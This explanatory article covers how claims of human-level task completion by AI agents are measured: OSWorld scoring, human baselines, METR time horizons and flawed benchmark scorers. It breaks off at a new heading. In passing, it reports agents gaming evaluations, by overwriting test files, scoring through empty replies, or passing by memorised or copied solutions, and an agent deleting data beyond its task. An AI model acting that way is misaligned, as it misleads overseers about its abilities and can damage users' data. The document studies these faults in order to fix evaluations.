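# Human-level task completion by AI agents: how it is defined and measured, and what robustness guarantees it would need

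## What a claim of human-level task completion says

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an office program. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one when software lets it click, type and run commands. The word has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and choice of tools. The paper adds that researchers apply the word both to systems that merely call a tool and to systems that pursue an objective over many steps, and that these two kinds of system need different tests.

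Companies that sell AI agents, organisations that test them and forecasters who try to predict the timing of their progress all compare them with people, usually using the phrase "human level". Employers, buyers and regulators may take this to mean that an agent can replace a competent person. Whether the claim justifies that conclusion depends a good deal on how the agent was compared with people.

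### One task, from instruction to score

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks of the kind people do on ordinary computers. One task is to delete Amazon's cookies (small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors) from the Chrome browser. A fixed collection of such tasks is called a task suite, or benchmark.

Before the agent starts, the test software loads a saved state of a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, and opens the files and programs that the task needs. Xie and colleagues often start a task midway, with windows already open, because people tend to want help in the middle of something. The agent then receives the instruction and a view of the screen, as a screenshot, a text listing of the buttons and fields, or both. It replies with a line of code that moves the mouse or presses keys, for instance to click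 at (300, 540). The virtual machine carries out the action and returns a new view of the screen. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

The harness is the software that passes screenshots to the model and the model's actions to the computer, keeps the history and counts the steps. It affects what the model can do. In 2024, for example, the OSWorld harness showed the model only its three most recent observations and actions.

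Scoring is automatic. Once the agent stops, one program copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine and another checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. These two programs, together called the scorer, award 1 for success, 0 for failure and, on some tasks, a fraction for partial success. The success rate is the average score across all attempts. The best agent of April 2024 reached 12.24%.

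### The six parts of the claim

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *Introducing GPT-5.4* plainly claims human-level performance, reporting that the model scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the suite, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The Next Web (2026) repeated both numbers on 5 March.

A complete claim of "human level" must specify six things: which people, which tasks, under what conditions, what counts as done, how often the agent succeeds, and what harm it does along the way. The table gives these details from OpenAI's announcement; the 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, which OpenAI cites for the human figure; and *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), in which XLANG Lab, the suite's maintainer, describes the revision.

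| Part | GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which people | Computer science students with basic software skills, new to these programs and tasks | Who the humans were |
| Which tasks | Desktop tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice, GIMP, VLC, Thunderbird, VS Code and system tools | How far the revised tasks match the ones the students did |
| What conditions | Screenshots in, mouse and keyboard out; the "xhigh" reasoning setting; a research environment | Step limit, time allowed, cost per task |
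| What counts as done | A script's check of the machine after the agent stops | How often the script is wrong |
| How often | 75.0%, averaged over the tasks | Number of runs, error bar |
| What harm | No figure | Damage to other data, actions outside the task |

The first row changes the meaning of the claim most. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, and this one comes from students who had not used the software before. It does not show how well an office worker with ten years of LibreOffice experience would do. The baseline also applies only to these tasks. Under the same set-up, people scored about 88% on 100 tasks from WebArena, an earlier suite of web tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds, compared with 112 seconds on OSWorld.

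The tasks changed after the students had finished. By July 2025 XLANG Lab had collected about 300 faults from AI companies and other users, and it fixed them mainly by rewriting scorers. Some websites had added CAPTCHAs or changed their layout. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and its scorer did not allow for both reasonable ways of treating the empty line between them. XLANG Lab kept the human estimate of about 72% from the original study, so GPT-5.4's score on the repaired tasks is compared with the students' score on the original ones. Only a new human study could show whether people would score higher on the repaired version. They would if the faulty scorers had also failed some of the students, and OpenAI's lead of 2.6 percentage points could then disappear.

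That lead is about ten tasks in a suite of 369. If the tasks are independent and scored pass or fail, the standard error of a 75% score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 369), or roughly 2.3 points, before counting any uncertainty in the human figure. Changes to the harness can also shift scores by more than the lead. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex, then 74.0% after it introduced a setting that preserves the full resolution of screenshots. XLANG Lab found that o3, an older OpenAI model, scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on the step limit. "About as good as beginners on this suite" seems a fair reading of the GPT-5.4 result, and a more secure one than "surpassing".

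A 75% success rate could mean that an agent completes three quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never, or that it completes any given task three times in four. The second kind of agent is tolerable where somebody can check the result and try again. OpenAI quotes a customer whose tests on property-tax and homeowners' association websites gave 95% success at the first attempt and 100% within three. The 100% figure is an example of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k equal to 3. This measure is suitable when retrying does no harm, but not for a task such as sending a payment.

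This kind of scorer may be unable to detect harm. A script that checked only for leftover Amazon cookies would pass an agent that had deleted every cookie in the browser and logged the user out of everything. The virtual machine protects real users from such damage, but that also leaves little reason to count it.

### Competing definitions of human level

In the same announcement, OpenAI made a second human-level claim, based on GDPval, a test of work products such as spreadsheets and presentations across 44 occupations. It claimed that GPT-5.4 matched or beat industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. This percentage counts head-to-head wins and ties against professionals, so it cannot be compared with the 75.0%.

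The general definitions differ over the same parts. Most of them come from debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced "levels of AGI" in the Google DeepMind paper *Position*. They objected that many earlier definitions did not specify which tasks or which people they referred to. To specify the people, they used percentiles of skilled adults. A Competent system performs at least at the 50th percentile, an Expert one at the 90th and an Exceptional one (originally "Virtuoso") at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. The comparison includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so people who cannot read English do not lower the standard for writing it.

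Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach its level on most cognitive tasks. They did not fix the share, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging overall, meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Emerging is the level below Competent. The idea of a scale with levels has lasted better than that rating, which is now a historical record.

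Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind and with some of the same authors, cite the levels as a first step but propose a different comparison group. They would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. These adults would take the same tests as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The tests cover ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and the result for each is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample across the whole range. Burnell and colleagues consider a system that falls below the median on even one faculty to have a significant weakness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a similar standard,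 the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult".

Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including the harness, because nobody will use the bare model. They admit it is odd that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters predict when a commercially available system will be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar does not rise as people get better at their work. A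 footnote on the same page gives a different test, which is beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In many occupations the best practitioner is far above the 90th percentile, so a forecast for one test does not apply to the other. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects lasting months. The other definitions leave the length of the work implicit.

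In an invented example, an agent prepares a company's accounts correctly 88% of the time. Nine in ten adults with a secondary education manage less than 30%, the median accountant manages 85%, and an accountant at the 90th percentile manages 96%. The agent beats nearly everyone in a representative sample, but compared with skilled adults it is Competent, not Expert, and it fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test. At a 97% success rate, it would still fail that test if each set of accounts cost six times what an accountant would charge. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A system that beat the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but fell below the ordinary adult in sustaining attention, might count as Competent under the 2023 levels while showing a significant weakness on the supposedly easier 2026 comparison with ordinary adults.

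### An average and a guarantee

All these definitions compare levels of performance. Morris and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute set no limit on how often a system may do a particular kind of damage. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, separately from its capabilities. They also insist that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the actual work before deployment.

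A higher average would not close that gap by itself. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that test scores rank systems without showing how much better one is than another. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. XLANG Lab made this kind of comparison in 2025, when it divided an agent's score of 60.76% by the human score of 72% and reported 84.4% of human capability. The value of an extra point also depends on the job. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, perhaps only the last fraction of a percent matters and anything less is equally useless, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs at any rate would be transformative. Computer work includes both kinds of job, since a poor draft of a presentation wastes a few minutes, while money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

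An average can also hide which kinds of task an agent fails most often. The students in the OSWorld study scored between 70.5% and 75.0% in every category of task, while the best agent of 2024 ranged from 3% on tasks that span several programs to 26.5% on VS Code and GIMP. Later agents may well be more consistent across categories, but a single overall score would not show whether they are.

A robustness guarantee is a justified statement that a named kind of failure stays below a stated rate under stated conditions. It needs a failure type F, a maximum rate p, conditions C and a level of confidence 1 − α:

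With confidence 1 − α, P(F occurs in one task | C) ≤ p.

For the cookie task, it might read: "With 95% confidence, the agent deletes anything other than Amazon's cookies in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, when the account holder gives the instruction, the browser is a stated version of Chrome, and no hostile web page is open."

The guarantee has to name the failure because failures differ in severity. Losing every saved password is much worse than leaving a cookie undeleted. The acceptable rate depends on how often the agent runs. At 1 in 10,000, an agent that does the task a thousand times a day could do the damage about once in ten days. The guarantee holds only under the stated conditions, and the CAPTCHAs and redesigned websites in OSWorld suggest how soon those can change. Confidence describes the evidence, not the agent. If an agent's true failure rate exceeds the limit, a statistical test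 at 95% confidence would wrongly certify it at most one time in twenty. Support can also come from a proof or a hard restriction on what the agent can access, in which case the confidence depends on the assumptions behind it.

GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% is compatible with a wrongful deletion rate of zero or of 1 in 100. The human score doesn't show how often people cause such harm, because Xie and colleagues recorded only how long the students took and whether their results were right. A guarantee against harm cannot replace a success rate either. An agent that immediately output FAIL on every task would never delete the wrong thing. It would also score 8.1% on the original OSWorld, more than most of the agents that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible by design and FAIL is the correct answer to them.

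## Choosing and measuring the human comparison group

OSWorld's student testers were only one possible comparison group. Experienced office administrators would probably have set a higher bar for GPT-5.4.

In a position paper, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from published AI evaluations. They argued that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. Their checklist covers how researchers design a baseline, recruit participants, run the test, analyze the results and report them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, AI developers should report much of the same information. Those without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

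### From recruitment to a human score

The people in a human baseline should come from the population the claim is about. If the claim is that an agent can do a bookkeeper's job, that population is working bookkeepers. A researcher who tests students or colleagues because they are available is measuring a different population. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited.

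Researchers then screen the recruits to decide whose scores count toward the human baseline. Suppose 10 of 100 recruits never work out how to open the test software and score zero, while the other 90 average 70%. The baseline is 63% with everybody included and 70% without those ten. Either figure could be right, depending on whether the claim is about people in general or people who know the software, but researchers should set the screening rule before seeing any scores.

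Researchers who recruit participants online now also have to screen out AI agents. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *CogArena* that an agent can sign up for an online study, pass its attention checks and submit answers that look like a person's, and that current detection methods miss it. Agents tested against a baseline from such a study could be compared partly with other agents.

Pay affects how hard people try and how long they take. A flat fee rewards people for finishing quickly, even if they do the task badly. An hourly wage removes that incentive, and a bonus for success gives people a reason to persist. Instructions and tools also affect performance. A person may need a practice round with an unfamiliar interface, and an agent may need explicit instructions about output format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the resources participants could use and to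 report any differences between the human test and the AI test.

With a time limit of, say, eight hours, someone who would have finished in ten counts as unable to do the task, and no measured time can exceed eight hours, however hard the task is.

The number of attempts is harder to match. METR typically runs each model eight times on each task, and the model starts each run with no memory of earlier runs. People remember a task they have already tried, so researchers normally recruit different people for repeat attempts. The spread in human results therefore reflects differences in ability as well as luck.

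Researchers also have to decide how to count people who give up. Suppose four people try a task. Two succeed, one after two hours and the other after eight. A third gives up after six hours, and the fourth submits a wrong answer after four. The success rate is 50%, but leaving out the person who gave up would raise it to 67%. The two successes took five hours on average, but that average ignores the ten hours the other two people worked without solving the task. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can include those hours. In its simplest version, researchers assume a constant chance of finishing in each hour and divide the total hours worked by the number of successes. Here that gives an estimated average of 20 / 2, or ten hours.

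### An average, a professional and a panel

In an invented example, an agent completes 65% of a suite's tasks. The average participant completes 60% and the median professional 75%. The researchers also credit a panel with any task that at least one member completes, and the panel reaches 100%. Dividing the agent's score by each of these gives 108%, 87% or 65% of "human performance", depending on the comparison group.

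The panel's score depends heavily on its size. If each member had an independent 60% chance of completing each task, a panel of *n* people would complete a share of 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84% for two people and 99% for five. A panel can therefore score near 100% even if none of its members would alone. Real failures are not independent, because many people tend to fail the same hard tasks, but adding members can never lower the score. A fairer comparison for a panel of five would be the agent's pass@5, which also counts a task as completed if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Under the same independence assumption, an agent with a 65% chance on every task would have a pass@5 of 99.5%.

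ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, shows how far these figures can diverge. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public, who averaged 60%. Yet each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, because the foundation left out any that weren't. A puzzle that ten people tried and only two solved would have qualified.

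The 100% figure is still useful because it shows that each puzzle has an answer that people can find, so a broken puzzle can't explain an agent's failure. But it does not measure how well an individual person performs. An agent that scored 65% on ARC-AGI-2 would beat the average test-taker, yet it would appear to trail "humans" by 35 points.

An average on its own also hides how much people vary. Beating a mean of 60% by five points is a minor achievement if people range from 20% to 95%, and a major one if nearly all of them fall between 57% and 63%. Fernandez and colleagues deal with this by scoring agents on psychology experiments with the formula

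score = Φ((x − μ) / σ),

where x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human participants, and Φ gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution that lies below a given point. An agent that equals the average participant scores 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation better scores 0.84. Where possible, the human figures come from data that the original studies released. That saves the cost of a new baseline but ties the comparison to whoever took part in those studies.

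### METR's baseliners

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of a task in skilled-human working time, so METR needs to know how long people take more than how often they succeed. It assigns tasks by hand to people with relevant expertise, called baseliners. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein rejects sampling people off the street because they would not be doing this work in real life. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For two people who took two and eight hours, that is √(2 × 8), or four hours. This gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would.

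Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried that timing only the people who succeed makes hard tasks look easier than they are. Someone who knows calculus may solve a simple differential equation about as quickly as most people multiply two-digit numbers by hand, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out because other benchmarks already measure it. He hopes what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires. A four-hour task on METR's scale therefore takes four hours for a person who already has the right skills, and the scale does not measure how rare those skills are.

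METR's baseliners are skilled, but they generally lack context, meaning familiarity with a particular code base, its history and its conventions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with maintainers on a small number of real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, work that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. A company that reads "four hours" as four hours of its own engineers' time could therefore badly overestimate an agent. Most of METR's suite consists of isolated tasks that need no prior knowledge of a code base, so a maintainer's advantage there should be smaller. Context matters most when someone applies the result to ordinary work inside a company.

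In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method, METR acknowledged that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. It estimated that different conventions for human times could shift the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

METR has estimated, rather than measured, how long humans take on most of its longest tasks. Its January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, 31 of which METR puts at eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The previous version had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as the suite grew. These long tasks matter most for measuring the strongest agents, which complete nearly all the short ones.

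METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the scale further. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reliable human baselines are also hard to get for very short tasks, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives as one reason for not reporting a horizon at a 99% success rate.

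How good an estimate of human effort is depends on who makes it and what they can see. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an example from a separate METR project on the cost of AI research. METR needed to know how much human work had gone into a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model, Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, though METR stressed that the number was very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that did not work, and someone who judges only the finished improvement could easily leave those hours out.

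### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measured times are not much better. He focuses on HCAST, the collection of software tasks that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite. METR used 286 successful human attempts at those 97 tasks, or about three per task, and recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin argues that results from such a small and similar group cannot generalise to software engineers as a whole, let alone to people in general.

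He also objects to how baseliners were paid. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. Those who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest to succeed got another bonus, of the full hourly rate times that average.

Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is five hours. The table shows what a successful baseliner would earn.

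| Result | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Total | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 4 hours, but somebody else is faster | $320 | $200 | $520 | $130 |
| Succeeds in 8 hours | $640 | $200 | $840 | $105 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours and is the fastest | $320 | $600 | $920 | $230 |

Witkin is right that baseliners have an incentive to work slowly, but its strength depends on their other options. Working slowly raises total pay for most baseliners but lowers their hourly pay. It therefore benefits someone who has nothing else to do that day, unless they expect to be the fastest, but someone with plenty of other paid work would do better to finish quickly.

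His two objections also imply opposite biases. Dawdling would lengthen the human times and make the agents look better, because each success would count as success on a longer task, while recruiting unusually capable people would shorten the times and make the agents look worse. To know which effect is larger, METR would need a second group of baseliners, recruited and paid differently.

Measuring human times for the long tasks might not cost very much. At $50 to $100 an hour, three eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 long tasks without measured times would cost about $31,000 to $62,000 before bonuses. The total would be higher because some tasks take longer than eight hours and some attempts would fail. Finding enough people with the right expertise may be harder than paying them.

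METR discusses some of the issues Witkin raises when explaining its method, although it does not mention Witkin by name. Rein argues that the sample should resemble the people who would do the work, rather than the general population. This is a good answer to the charge that METR did not sample people in general, but it does not address the risk that engineers from one network resemble each other more than they resemble other engineers.

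Rein says that people fail tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty. METR may have misjudged their expertise, the test software may have broken, or they may have become bored. Because METR pays bonuses for success, some may also quit a task early to try others they expect to complete. He thinks survival analysis could use the failures but would need more people per task. METR's January note gives the same reason for leaving failures out and adds that applying one convention consistently mattered most. Consistency protects comparisons between models, but it does less to support a claim such as "this agent can do five-hour tasks", which depends on the human times being accurate.

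*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with the baseliners' own success rates instead of a fixed 50%. The same uncertainty about why people failed affects this comparison.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses METR's data and helps to show which of these problems matter. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but that figure may rest on two or three successes, leave out several failures, or be a rule-of-thumb estimate for a task that no baseliner completed. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to each model's time horizon and to the doubling time, which is how long the leading models' horizon takes to double. AI wrote practically all the code, which is public along with its documentation.

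The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's human time | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

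The last row means that a reported horizon of five hours could really be about two hours or more than eleven.

Having only a few baseliners per task matters less when there are many tasks. If people typically differ by a factor of 2.3 and their differences are independent, the geometric mean of three people's times will typically be off by a factor of about 2.3^(1/√3), or 1.6. That is a large error for a single task, but across a hundred tasks or more the errors largely cancel, because some times are too long and others too short. Adding tasks does not cancel an error that all the baseliners share, so Witkin's complaint that METR recruited from one network is more serious than his complaint that it had about three people per task.

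Counting failed attempts raises the horizons because six hours of work without success is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. The size of the increase depends on why baseliners stopped, the issue Rein raised. If many stopped because they were bored or the software broke, treating their failures as evidence of difficulty would make the estimated human times too long. The 28–47% range is consistent with METR's own view that its conventions could change the estimates by a factor of more than 1.25.

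The doubling time is more stable than the horizons because, if every human time is too short by the same factor, correcting it multiplies every model's horizon by that factor and leaves the time between doublings unchanged. The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. Suppose the correct time for a task is a·t^β, where t is the time METR recorded and a and β are constants. A horizon of h then becomes a·h^β, and a doubling time of D becomes D/β. With β = 1.2, for example, a doubling time of seven months would become 5.8 months.

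ErnestScribbler's post identifies one possible error of this kind and asks METR for the data needed to test it. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, who would finish them faster than the people given the easy tasks would have. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, β would be above 1, and agents would be improving faster than METR's trend implies. Overestimating how long the untimed tasks take would have the opposite effect.

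Trends on other benchmarks may not settle the matter either. METR has published a comparison across several fields, but Witkin replies in a comment on Transformer, which published his article, that annotators guessed many of the human times in those benchmarks. If the guesses share a bias, agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than it looks.

### When the people may use AI

All the baselines so far aim to measure people without AI assistance, but *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) allowed it. It tests whether a model can build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder has to question a simulated customer, explore the company's systems, write the agent and submit it for scoring on new data.

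For each of the seven tasks, Srivastava and colleagues recruited two people who had not written the task. They had a soft limit of four hours, and they worked with the same simulated customer and were scored the same way as the models. They could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison agent also ran on Opus 4.8, so the experiment compared a person using the model with the same model in a harness without a person.

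| What the builder had to make | Two human attempts | Opus 4.8 alone (mean of three builds) |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer-call records | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance reviewer | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slide generator | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service agent | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer-data assistant | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank support agent | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

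The agent beat the average of the two people on three tasks, the weaker of the two on four, and the better of the two only on slides. It tied with the weaker person on the bank agent. With only two people per task, a single recruit can decide the result. The agent's averages also exclude attempts that produced nothing usable.

People seem to have contributed most by asking questions. They drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated customer held back until asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Opus 5, the best of the models. Srivastava and colleagues did not test people without Claude, so we can't tell from the table how much of the human score is due to Claude.

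Whether people in the comparison group should be allowed to use AI depends on the claim. An employer deciding whether an agent could replace an engineer should compare it with an engineer who has the usual tools, which for many engineers now include AI. A claim about how the abilities of machines compare with those of people requires a group that works without AI. The difference between people with and without AI measures how much the AI helps them.

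An AI-assisted baseline also goes out of date whenever a better assistant appears. Opus 5 scored 55.7% on the suite's main measure, which takes the lowest score across three builds, while Opus 4.8 scored 39.9%. Comparing Opus 5 with people who had only Opus 4.8 would give it an advantage that those people could remove by switching to Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's fixed 2025 standard avoids this problem but is less useful for judging whether an agent would outperform the people an employer could hire later.

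### Baselines for agents already in use

Companies that use agents often have no baseline. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers in 2025 and analysed the responses about systems in production or pilot use. Only 39% of teams compared their agent with a non-agent alternative. These alternatives include existing software as well as people, so the share with a human baseline is probably lower. Another 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed.

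Sometimes the old way of working is hard to isolate for comparison. One company in the study replaced a human-resources process that combined staff procedures with older software, so there was no single person or program to test against the agent. Before replacing the process, the company could still have recorded how long it took as a whole and how often it went wrong.

Among the practitioners who did evaluate an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. The sample consists of teams that went on to deploy or pilot an agent, so teams whose agent lost the comparison are less likely to appear in it. Some interviewees also reported that agents that take minutes to respond are ten times as fast as human baselines, but this doesn't show whether the agents make more mistakes than the people who did the work before.

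## Deciding whether a task was completed

The result of a comparison between people and an agent depends on the scorer that marks their work, as well as on which people are chosen. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the skill the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer accepts an attempt if, and only if, the agent completed the task.

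Suppose an agent must add up the invoices in a folder as a test. The test lacks task validity if somebody has left a finished report in the folder, because the agent can copy the total without adding anything. It lacks outcome validity if the scorer only checks whether the right number appears in the agent's reply, because an agent that lists every number from 1 to 100,000 will probably pass.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

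Zhu and colleagues collected 17 task suites that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They drew on the suites' known faults, earlier research and their own experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and how developers report results. They then scored ten of the suites, giving one point for each checklist item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure how much the faults mattered. Seven suites had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

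| Task suite | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that returns nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any job |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
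| WebArena (web tasks) | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks only) | Websites changed after the suite's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, the customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses such requests, so the scorer checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% of an agent running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, even though it never answers the customer. OSWorld has a milder version of this problem, because it also rewards an agent that always gives up. Developers could easily expose such faults by publishing the score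 of a do-nothing agent next to their results.

The table mixes different kinds of effect. The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, and it does not mean that the published scores were worthless. The OSWorld figure may be an upper limit. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 tasks (28%) were broken, so the agent could have gained 28 points only by passing all 13 after repair.

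According to the checklist, scorers that compare a computer's state before and after an attempt should also check parts the agent had no reason to change. This check would catch the agent that deletes every cookie to get rid of Amazon's.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

Careful review does not remove all such faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen, to check that the problem is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI created the suite in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping those that seemed sound.

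OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a second audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered. OpenAI chose these tasks because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

The 59.4% therefore applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 if all the others are sound. That is still more than the 5% to 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks, estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's choice of tasks also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject correct work, since those tests make models fail. Tests that accept wrong work would be more common among the tasks that o3 passed, which OpenAI did not audit.

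Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution did not need. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. Other tests were too broad, checking for fixes that the task did not describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

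A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix from its training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the release notes that introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Memorization undermines task validity because an agent can pass without being able to work out a fix.

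OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a suite of longer tasks, but withdrew that advice after auditing the suite later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the suite, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the suite is broken. These percentages assume that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound.

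The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If nobody could pass the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so models must have passed some of them. This is partly because some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. Neither figure is large enough to account for a score of 80.3%. The other possible explanations are lucky guesses about unstated requirements, memorized solutions and copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the suite after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code.

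### Correcting a score for scorer errors

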